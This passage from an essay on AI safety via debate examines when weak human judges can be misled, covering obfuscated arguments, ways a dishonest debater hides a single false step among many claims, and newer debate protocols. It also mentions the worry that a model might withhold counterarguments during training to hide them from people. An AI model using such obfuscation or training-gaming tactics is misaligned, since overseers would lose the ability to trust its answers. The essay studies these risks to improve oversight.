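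Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) state that their result holds only if careful people with enough time can check the complete argument. Their protocol therefore saves time for a judge who could have checked every step, but it has no guarantee for a judge who could study the contract for a year and still not understand it.

The model also defines a correct step as one that human raters would accept. In one of the paper's examples, a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If the raters cannot recognise a methodological flaw, their vote will still give a percentage, and the debate would produce a correct prediction of their opinion without establishing whether the study is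 sound.

Human judgment is also the reason for having a second debater. A theorem from 1992 shows that a fast judge who asks random questions can check any PSPACE answer with the help of one untrusted adviser. That method requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has such a description of human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that this is why researchers turned to competing debaters. They also show that one adviser is sometimes enough. If the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the judgments wrong, the judge can check a random sample of them. But if it depends on every judgment being right, sampling is not enough, and the judge still needs an opponent to point to the error.

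### Five premises

The argument that debate helps a weak judge needs all of the following to be true:

1. The final step is checkable. In the prime example, the judge can find out whether 15 is prime.
2. The judge can see that the steps connect. Alice's counts for the two halves have to add up to her count for the whole.
3. Debaters cannot fake the facts they quote. Prime counting needs no quotations, but a debate about a contract needs the judge to see the actual text.
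4. The honest side can find the flaw. Bob knows that Alice's error lies above 8.
5. The debaters are evenly matched and really opposed. Bob is capable of beating Alice and tries to.

The premises about checking, connecting and quoting may fail if the judge does not understand the subject. The other two premises are about the debaters, but such a judge will find it harder to notice when those premises fail.

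### When the judge cannot check or connect the steps

Even a debate about counting primes can end on a step that such a judge cannot decide. Alice could reach seven primes by counting 1 as a prime, as some nineteenth-century mathematicians did. She would claim five primes up to 8, and Bob would narrow the dispute to whether 1 is prime. Division cannot settle this, because 1 has no divisor except itself. Mathematicians now exclude 1 by definition, and a judge who does not know that cannot decide, just as the non-programmer could not with the Python range. Irving and colleagues hope that judges can sometimes check the form of an inference without knowing its terms, and give an example from category theory, but a judge cannot learn from an argument's form which definition mathematicians use.

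The connections between steps are just as important and easier to overlook. If the judge accepted that one prime in 9–12 and one in 13–16 make three in 9–16, Alice's false total would stand, because both smaller counts are true and Bob could not refute either. Nobody makes that mistake in addition, but most arguments combine their sub-claims in other ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that people can easily verify how the sub-claims determine the main claim. In its example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the correct published papers support it. A statistician might object that the papers all reuse one dataset, so their number means little, but a layperson may find the majority rule reasonable. Irving and colleagues say that combining evidence works perfectly when the operation is as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

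Quoted facts are the least affected of the three. A judge who understands nothing of a medical paper can still confirm that a quoted sentence appears in it. The judge may not notice that the sentence refers to mice, but the opponent can quote another sentence that mentions mice, which the judge will understand. This kind of correction is harder for the judge to follow when the missing context is as technical as the original quotation.

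Debaters can exploit these weaknesses. Alice chooses how to divide her claim, so she can place a false connection where the judge is most likely to accept it. A dishonest Bob can attack the true step that looks most wrong. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. They require human input to be reliable on the questions that judges actually receive. They exclude questions about values and choose AI research and development, a field in which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

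### When the opponent does not do its part

The original theorem assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments in which only one supporting claim is false and neither debater can feasibly find it. An expert judge would do no better here than a layperson, because neither debater can point out the flaw.

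Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both sides so that the debaters are equally able. If speaking first or second gave one side an advantage, the judge could compare two debates with the order reversed. However, neither copy will challenge an error that the model cannot detect. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to assume equal ability and proper incentives.

Buhl and colleagues worry that debaters may only appear to oppose each other. A model might withhold certain good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning of them, and so never be rewarded for using them. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Opposition can also hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of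 mistakes. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate exists because developers cannot assume that models have that goal.

A judge who knows the subject can partly make up for a weak or unwilling opponent. An accountant judging a debate about a company's books might spot a suspicious entry that Bob did not challenge, and ask about it. A judge without that knowledge sees only that Bob raised no objection, which would also happen if Alice were right.

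Lechner and colleagues also doubt the comparison with complexity theory more generally. The theorem describes debaters who can compute more than the judge, but the researchers expect the main advantage of AI systems to be knowledge of facts about the world that people have not learned. Prime counting is a poor model of that situation because the judge knows every relevant definition and could, with enough patience, count the primes alone.

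## When the deciding step uses concepts the judge does not have

A debate about an expert subject may end on a sentence whose words the judge does not know, whereas a debate about counting primes ends with a division that any judge can do. Irving and colleagues raise this problem using a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake in the proof is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge has never seen this mathematics, so the debaters must continue until they disagree about a single simple inference.

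### An inference about functors

Their example of such an inference comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies kinds of structure and the translations between them, called functors.

| Statement | Who accepts it | What a mathematician might add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor | Both | It is the forgetful functor from groups to sets |
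| 2. Forgetful functors are unique | Both | There are many, so the statement must mean this one |
| 3. Left adjoints are unique | Both | Any two match perfectly but need not be identical |
| 4. The free functor from sets to groups is unique | Only Bob | The same qualification applies |

The judge can rule against Alice without knowing what a functor is, because the argument has the same familiar form as this one. Anna's mother-in-law is the mother of Anna's husband. Anna has only one husband, and everyone has only one mother, so Anna has only one mother-in-law. Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the last.

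Alice cannot go back and reject statement 3, then statement 2, and so on, because she claimed to have found the *first* mistake, which commits her to every statement before it.

The verdict establishes that Alice contradicted herself. Whether the free functor really is unique also depends on the three loosely worded premises that the judge took from the debaters. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, such as the integers with addition. A forgetful functor drops some structure, in this case the rule. Rings have both addition and multiplication, so one forgetful functor can drop the addition and another the multiplication. Statement 2 is therefore false as worded, and a cleverer Alice would have attacked it. Bob would then have had to reword the premise in front of a judge who could not tell whether the change was a harmless correction or a concession.

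The word "unique" is also ambiguous. If it means "exactly one", statements 3 and 4 are both false, so Alice was right to reject statement 4 but should also have rejected statement 3. If it means "one, apart from relabelling", both are true. A dishonest debater could use one meaning in statement 3 and the other in statement 4. The judge would probably notice a similar trick in the family example, because they know that "mother" can mean a birth mother or an adoptive one.

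If neither debater challenges an error, the debate does not protect the judge from it. For example, two copies of a model that had learned a wrong definition would agree on it, and the judge would see no dispute to look into. The judge then needs an outside check, such as a textbook, a second debate between different models, or an expert who spot-checks undisputed premises. A textbook may not help much, since the definition of a left adjoint uses several other terms the judge would have to look up.

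### Checking form without meaning

Irving and colleagues expect their example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking logical statements containing words they do not understand. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) gives a partial answer. It compared people with the language models of the time on reasoning problems, some of which used made-up words. On the simplest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, people were highly accurate and nonsense words made little difference. People were only moderately accurate on syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. They were also slightly biased towards calling nonsense syllogisms valid, which in a debate would help a debater whose argument contained an invalid step.

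A judge who knows what the words mean has an extra check on an argument. Nobody accepts "All dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all dogs are cats." The argument "All daxes are wugs, all blicks are wugs, so all daxes are blicks" has the same faulty form, but its conclusion is not obviously absurd.

Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which models preferred plausible conclusions to implausible ones, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

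### Concepts that resist definition

Most expert reasoning, unlike a valid mathematical inference, depends on what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of medical malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Suppose both debaters agree that a surgeon waited six hours but dispute whether a competent surgeon would have done so. No formal rule leads from "six hours" to "incompetent". Surgeons learn how long is too long from many cases, which a debater cannot compress into a sentence.

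A judge can also go wrong when evidence is strong only in combination. Suppose five independent findings are each twice as likely if an answer is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one finding raises the probability that the answer is true to 67%, and all five raise it to 97%. Bob can pick one finding and correctly argue that it proves little, but a judge who takes this as a refutation of Alice's case will reject an answer that is very probably true.

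Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They would want experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. The judge must also decide whether the findings are independent. If all five come from the same patients, they may provide little more evidence than one finding, which would lower the probability from 97% towards 67%. A judge unfamiliar with the concept of independence may not see why.

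Even a dispute about an average can depend on a concept the judge lacks. Debaters who disagree about the mean of a large dataset can keep splitting it and arguing over one part, as they did with the primes, but the judge has to understand how they define the parts. A part defined as "patients whose scans the network groups together" is harder to understand than one defined as "patients over 60."

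Sometimes the judge lacks a whole method of reasoning. A judge who lived before probability theory would have had to trust that multiplying odds was valid. Irving and colleagues think future arguments may rely on methods that nobody has today, and that a debater might be unable to convince a judge that such a method is sound. Shah and colleagues describe AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. If a system's best reason for an answer has no equivalent in human concepts, it will have to argue from a weaker one.

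### Judging a few statements at a time

A debate can also be too long to follow even when each step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand any three in a row but never the whole. In theory, that is enough to judge the debate, just as a novice can check a game of Go one move at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal judge needs to read very little of the transcript.

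The theory works because each statement can carry forward everything the next step needs, as a Go board does, but ordinary arguments depend on definitions given much earlier. If statement 4 uses "significant" to mean "unlikely to be due to chance" and statement 60 uses it to mean "large", no window of three statements contains both. Someone with expertise might catch the change from statement 60 alone, because an expert knows what the word should mean there.

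Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran a test in which judges saw even less. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough to the judges.

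Without any argument, judges gave true and false claims the same median probability, 50%. With two levels of argument, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and three other settings it reported had accuracies of 55% to 67%.

In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations. The judges missed the gap even though they knew all the words. They could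 also have settled the matter by reading a one-page review, but a judge who knows no category theory has no such shortcut.

### Teaching the judge and questioning definitions

One reply is that a debater can teach the judge the missing concept. Explaining the Python range took one sentence. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a harder case, an informal debate about whether two complexity classes, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both classes contain problems that programs can solve using random choices. A BPP program must be right at least two-thirds of the time, while a PP program need only be right more than half the time, by any margin. The debaters could show the judge a snippet of a definition from Wikipedia.

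Even the layperson who was present during the debate sided with the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

Teaching the judge a concept also takes longer statements, and a dishonest debater can exploit the extra length. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, limits of up to 150 words stopped debaters from exploiting the judge's errors, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes in depth. Learning to convince the judge of the true solution was much harder for the critic than learning to point out a mistake. Irving and colleagues also favour short statements, because they think a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate someone into doing something dangerous.

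Carro and colleagues tested whether what judges learn from a debate helps them answer related questions. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the judges learned anything useful.

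Another reply is that the opponent can attack a bad definition. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. One idea from that research was cross-examination, in which a debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent and quote its answer to the judge.

Suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Bob can instead ask the earlier copy, which does not know which count he will challenge, whether each range includes 5. Whatever it answers, Alice must either drop a prime or admit that she counted 5 twice.

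Cross-examination can expose a definition that shifts, but it does not help the judge with one that is consistently wrong. If Alice always counts 1 as a prime, her answers will agree with each other.

### A minimum ability for judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a threshold between strong and weak judges, and whether these remedies are enough may depend on which side the judge is on. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have invented and check whether it is consistent. A weak judge may accept whatever supports their biases, in which case training teaches debaters to appeal to those biases.

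The paper gives two ways this intuition could be wrong. The range of abilities between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The second possibility fits missing concepts well, since someone who is good at judging a debate about holidays may be hopeless at judging one about functors.

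Majority voting can turn a small difference in judges' ability into a large difference in accuracy. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2%. Judges who lack the same concept are likely to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent and adding more of them helps less. When Carro and colleagues combined non-experts' verdicts into group decisions, accuracy after the debate was 62.5% with simple voting and 65.3% with weighted voting.

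The evidence suggests that the threshold, if there is one, does not depend only on whether the judge already knows the answer. The people in that study began below chance and improved. The three small open-source models all lost accuracy when they judged without instructions about what to believe, but the loss was statistically significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which had started well above chance.

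How the judge uses the arguments may matter more. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts from five pairs of debater and judge models. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge had checked the claims for itself in 91% to 100% of the correct debate verdicts they reviewed. In the other two pairs, the figure was 61% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 53% with one. The sample is small, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of checking from that of general ability. The tasks were code and logic puzzles, which a diligent judge can check. An equally diligent judge who lacks the relevant concepts may still have to take the critic's word or go by how confident each debater sounds.

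Research suggests that training helps people see how arguments fit together. The British Psychological Society reports a study in which psychologists spotted nearly 80% of weak arguments and students spotted 60%. The psychologists were also better at recognising the link between a claim and its evidence, which Ought's judges often missed. However, the psychologists took more time, which may explain part of the difference.

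Judges who understand the concepts can still judge badly. *For the Sake of Argument* reports an experiment in which law students and recent graduates acted as judges. When the law was a clear rule, hearing legal argument made them less likely to follow the rule's plain meaning and more likely to choose the outcome they personally preferred.

Judges might improve with training. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites forecasting research in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. It suggests that researchers might find or train "superjudges" in a similar way. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. For questions that nobody can check, researchers would have to select judges by their results on other questions and assume the skill carries over.

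### Admitting that a question cannot be settled

If the judge lacks the concepts needed to decide and a debater cannot teach them enough, the debate should end without an answer. Irving and colleagues use a long board game to show how a debater could justify admitting ignorance.

Suppose the question is who would win a game of Go, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question can be answered; otherwise, Alice has justified her claim. She can't justify it just by pointing out that very long games exist, because researchers have constructed games lasting more than 10^47 moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

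When the judge lacks a concept, Alice can make the equivalent claim that nobody could teach it to them within the debate. Bob can try to prove her wrong by teaching it. But the outcome is less clear than in a board game, because the judge has only their own sense of having understood. A liar with a simple, false explanation may leave the judge feeling better informed than an honest debater who says that the subject takes months to learn.

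Training will encourage admissions of ignorance only if they win more often than bluffing. If a confident false answer wins 60% of a judge's verdicts, an honest admission must win more than 60%. If the admission counted as a draw, worth half a win, bluffing would still be the better strategy.

Judges can also decline to give a verdict, which *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) let them do when they were not sure enough of the answer. This option helps only if judges know when they are guessing. In the data from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of all verdicts were that confident.

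An honest answer of "cannot be settled" shows developers that they do not have an answer, so they can consult an expert, look for more evidence or leave the question out of training. A successful lie looks like any other winning answer, so training rewards it and people may act on it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that delay is usually a safe fallback for decisions about long-term safety, even if it is not the best choice. The paper contrasts this with a driver whose brakes have failed, who may not know whether to swerve left or right but has to choose immediately.

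## When a false argument cannot be refuted in time

A judge who does not understand a question relies on the opposing debater to find the flaw in a false argument. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could do this because he was able to count the primes in each half of the range. On harder questions, a debater may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to say which step of the argument for it is mistaken.

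### How the problem came to light

OpenAI researchers encountered this problem in 2019 while holding debates between people on physics puzzles. Under their rules, an argument was presumed correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument that was slightly flawed but too large for either side to understand. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that new rules had dealt with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and several other tricks. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for the oversized argument, which they called the obfuscated argument problem.

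Irving and others had already warned that honest play might require too much computation. Barnes and Christiano then found that people could often use ordinary language to build false arguments that could not be refuted in time. They thought they could build one for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

If the judge rejected every argument that an opponent calls flawed, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long true argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. To the judge, this looks almost the same as an honest Bob objecting to a false argument whose mistake he cannot find in time.

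| | Long true argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | A mistake is very unlikely | A mistake is very unlikely |
| What Bob says | There is a mistake, but I can't say where | There is a mistake, but I can't say where |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |
| Who is lying | Bob | Alice |

### A recipe for hiding an error

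Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and encryption systems depend on this being very hard to do.

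Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would make a debate fail, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. Their general method is harder to spot. Alice looks for a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts that the sub-claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends both statements in the same way.

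Suppose she has to defend the false claim that a bridge will hold a heavy lorry, and neither debater knows which of two mills supplied the steel. Alice makes two claims:

1. The steel came from the older mill.
2. If the steel came from the older mill, the bridge will hold.

In formal logic, an if-statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the steel came from the older mill, claim 2 is false. If it did not, claim 1 is false. Exactly one claim is false in either case, but Bob cannot tell which because he doesn't know where the steel came from. Alice can split each claim again using another fact that neither of them knows. Each round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds Bob faces 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

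### One wrong step in a thousand

An argument might have 1,000 steps and a conclusion that is true only if every step is right. Either all the steps are right or exactly one is wrong, and neither debater can tell which is the case. If one is wrong and Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. The debater defending the argument therefore wins every debate when it is true and, on average, 999 out of 1,000 when it is false. This difference would barely affect training, and a slight advantage in how the false answer sounds could outweigh it.

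The judge could ignore Bob and check steps directly, but this helps very little until they have checked nearly all of them. The table compares a judge who starts at 50% with one who starts at 1% because they have independent reasons to think the conclusion is almost certainly false. It assumes that every step they check is right.

| Steps checked | Belief in the conclusion, starting at 50% | Belief in the conclusion, starting at 1% |
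|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.03% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 52.6% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| 900 | 90.9% | 9.2% |
| 948 | 95.1% | 16.3% |

Real judges also make mistakes, and one who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would find about ten "errors" in a true argument of this length. Even reading every step would therefore not settle whether the argument is true. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single sub-claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

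### Why a judge with no view suffers most

The second judge in the table rejects the conclusion throughout but never finds the error. People do the same when shown a "proof" that 1 equals 2. They know the conclusion is false, so they know a step must be wrong, and they can look for the division by zero later. A judge with no view on the conclusion cannot reason this way and sees only that both debaters sound reasonable.

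An independent view often depends on concepts that the judge lacks. A physicist knows that the water level stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Alice could divide the same question into dozens of claims about the pressure on different parts of the ice. If these claims lead to a different answer, the principle shows that one of them must be wrong, but not which one. Bob can try to teach the judge the principle, but Alice can dispute it with another long argument.

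Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning. An honest debater who has solved many similar problems may also feel that the opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling is hard to put into words.

One way to resolve the debate without finding the error is for an honest Alice to persuade the judge that her argument is easy to search for mistakes, so Bob would have found one if it existed. In the RSA example, a mathematician would accept this claim about a proof that the primality test works but reject it about a search for factors. A judge who knows neither subject has to rely on a debater to say which argument is easier to search.

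When people can check the answer to a question themselves, the judge can ignore Alice's argument, however long it is. For example, anyone with suitable software can test whether RSA-2048 is prime, and engineers can load the bridge gradually and measure how far it bends.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trust in arguments that are either small enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to hold unless they contain many flaws. In complexity terms, they had hoped debate would reach PSPACE or beyond, but they expected debaters with limited computing power to reach only MA. Roughly, MA contains the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full, with some use of random choices. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified this way.

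### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrated in 2023 with a legal contract, deals with obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument before Bob replies. Bob can then check every step and point to the error. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs much less. Under the assumptions of their theorems, this holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

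The rule blocks the RSA trick. To show by division that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to rule out candidates up to about 10^308, which is too many to write down. But the rule also excludes any true argument that is too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this burden for software. The debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the debater would only have to explain the parts that the opponent questioned.

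This burden is heavier when the judge doesn't know the subject. An engineer might accept "the load is within the limit for this beam" as one step, but a layperson would need to be told what a load is and where the limit comes from, and to be shown the calculation.

### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching form of the original game but changes the opponent's task. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim by Alice, the prover, is to be true.

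1. Alice gives an answer and divides her case into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She divides that sub-claim further, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one.

Alice earns a reward if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Before the last round, the error is measured by comparing Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new probabilities for its parts.

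Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten new sub-claims, he will be off by about 1 percentage point in the next round. She gains almost nothing from an error that even she cannot locate, whereas under the old rules she would probably have won.

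The drawback is that Bob can treat a true argument in the same way. Faced with 1,000 correct steps, he can say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but almost right about every step, so Alice earns very little by correcting him. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if giving every sub-claim a chance of at most ε of being wrong changes the verdict on the main claim with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000.

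If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as erring on the side of safety, and when the judge cannot check the answer, rejecting a true one is better than accepting a false one. But some true answers will lose even when both debaters know they are true. Many mathematical proofs probably have this problem, because one bad step can invalidate them. The paper suggests that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

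The guarantee against false arguments has limits too:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.
- The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) when Alice makes q sub-claims at a time. This is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that nobody could run in practice, since it needs access to the correct answers. Training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

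An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

### Limiting how much depends on one claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates by the protocol's rules.

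The paper gives the example of a claim decided by a majority of the published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are correct and support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of catching her. If she instead says that 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and his chance would then be one in 50.

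| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Bob's chance of catching her | ρ | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 11 |
| 58 of 99 | 9 | 16% | 6.4 | 18 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 149 |

If the debaters had agreed in advance on a limit of 4, only the first two arguments would be acceptable. Bob has to understand how the sub-claims combine, but he can apply the limit and choose a paper to check without knowing anything about the papers.

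The technical name for ρ is fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about have a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. This is the same requirement as stability in prover-estimator debate.

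A single round may not be enough, because whether a paper is correct can itself be a hard question. Alice then divides that question too. If the debate goes d levels deep, Bob's chance of staying on a false claim at every level is at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters need roughly ρ^d debates to catch a lie. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, they need about 64 debates. A full search through three levels, with 99 sub-claims per claim, would cover 970,299 sub-claims at the lowest level.

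*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound. Suppose a judge and an honest Bob work together on an argument in which ρ is the same at every level and each claim at the bottom asks a different question. To be right at least 95% of the time, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments, including any that Bob predicts instead of asking a person. For the argument of 1,000 steps, that is 900 judgments. No set of rules can get below this bound as long as debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for or predicting individual judgments. All the theoretical work on debate so far has made that assumption.

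The new rules improve on prover-estimator debate by working on every individual question instead of on average, and by making honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But they accept the same arguments as before, so a true answer supported only by a long, fragile chain of reasoning still loses.

Chen and colleagues argue that fragile conclusions based on human judgment deserve suspicion anyway, because people often make mistakes and a conclusion that changes when a few answers change does not mean much. They suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with slips of attention, but not when the question requires a concept that everyone lacks.

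### How much the judge has to read

The amount the judge has to read causes none of this difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. By their formula, an argument of 1,000 steps requires only 13 bits. They also show that this number cannot be reduced much. If the answer to a question depends on all n bits of its input, the judge needs at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read could lower that minimum by at most about three bits.

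The 13 bits are useful only if Bob knows which step to name, as a debater with unlimited computing power would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with realistic limits, and what happens when the judge has to consult human values. Doubly-efficient debate can also reduce the human's part to a single judgment, but the debaters then have to work through the entire argument. For obfuscated arguments, searching for the error takes much more work than the human's reading.

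### What people must still get right

All three protocols still assume that people judge the final sub-claims correctly and recognise when the sub-claims settle the main claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lets the rules exclude a division that is valid but hard to verify, so Alice has to find one that people can easily follow. But a layperson who accepted the majority rule for the 99 papers would still have to decide whether one of them is correct.

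Even random mistakes by the judge seriously weaken a protocol of this kind, because it relies on rare events. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a perfect judge never rules against an honest Alice and rules against a dishonest one in at least 1 debate out of 64, so a single loss shows that Alice is dishonest. If the judge gets 30% of the final sub-claims wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 30% of her debates and a dishonest one might lose only 30.6%. It would take tens of thousands of debates to tell them apart. At a 50% error rate, both lose equally often. Systematic mistakes could even favour the dishonest side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic errors in human input among the problems that future protocols need to address.

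Alice could divide each claim further until a layperson can judge the pieces, but each additional level multiplies the number of debates by ρ. If a layperson needs four more levels of explanation than a statistician to judge whether a paper is correct, and ρ is 4, the layperson's verdict takes 256 times as many debates. This assumes that the explanation eventually reaches claims the layperson can judge.

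## Judging the debaters instead of the subject

If no explanation can break the question down into claims the judge can assess, the judge cannot decide it on its merits but may still be able to tell which debater to believe. When two doctors disagree about whether an operation is necessary, patients do not know who is right, but they can ask which doctor has been right before and which one earns a fee for operating.

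In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice either has no opinion on the subject or isn't confident enough in that opinion to choose between the experts, and cannot become an expert before deciding. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between deciding whom to believe by assessing the issue yourself and doing so by assessing the reliability of the people testifying. It calls assessing the issue extremely unpromising because training gives experts such an advantage.

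Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might let a novice assess experts in a similar way.

| Source of evidence | What a patient might notice about two doctors |
|---|---|
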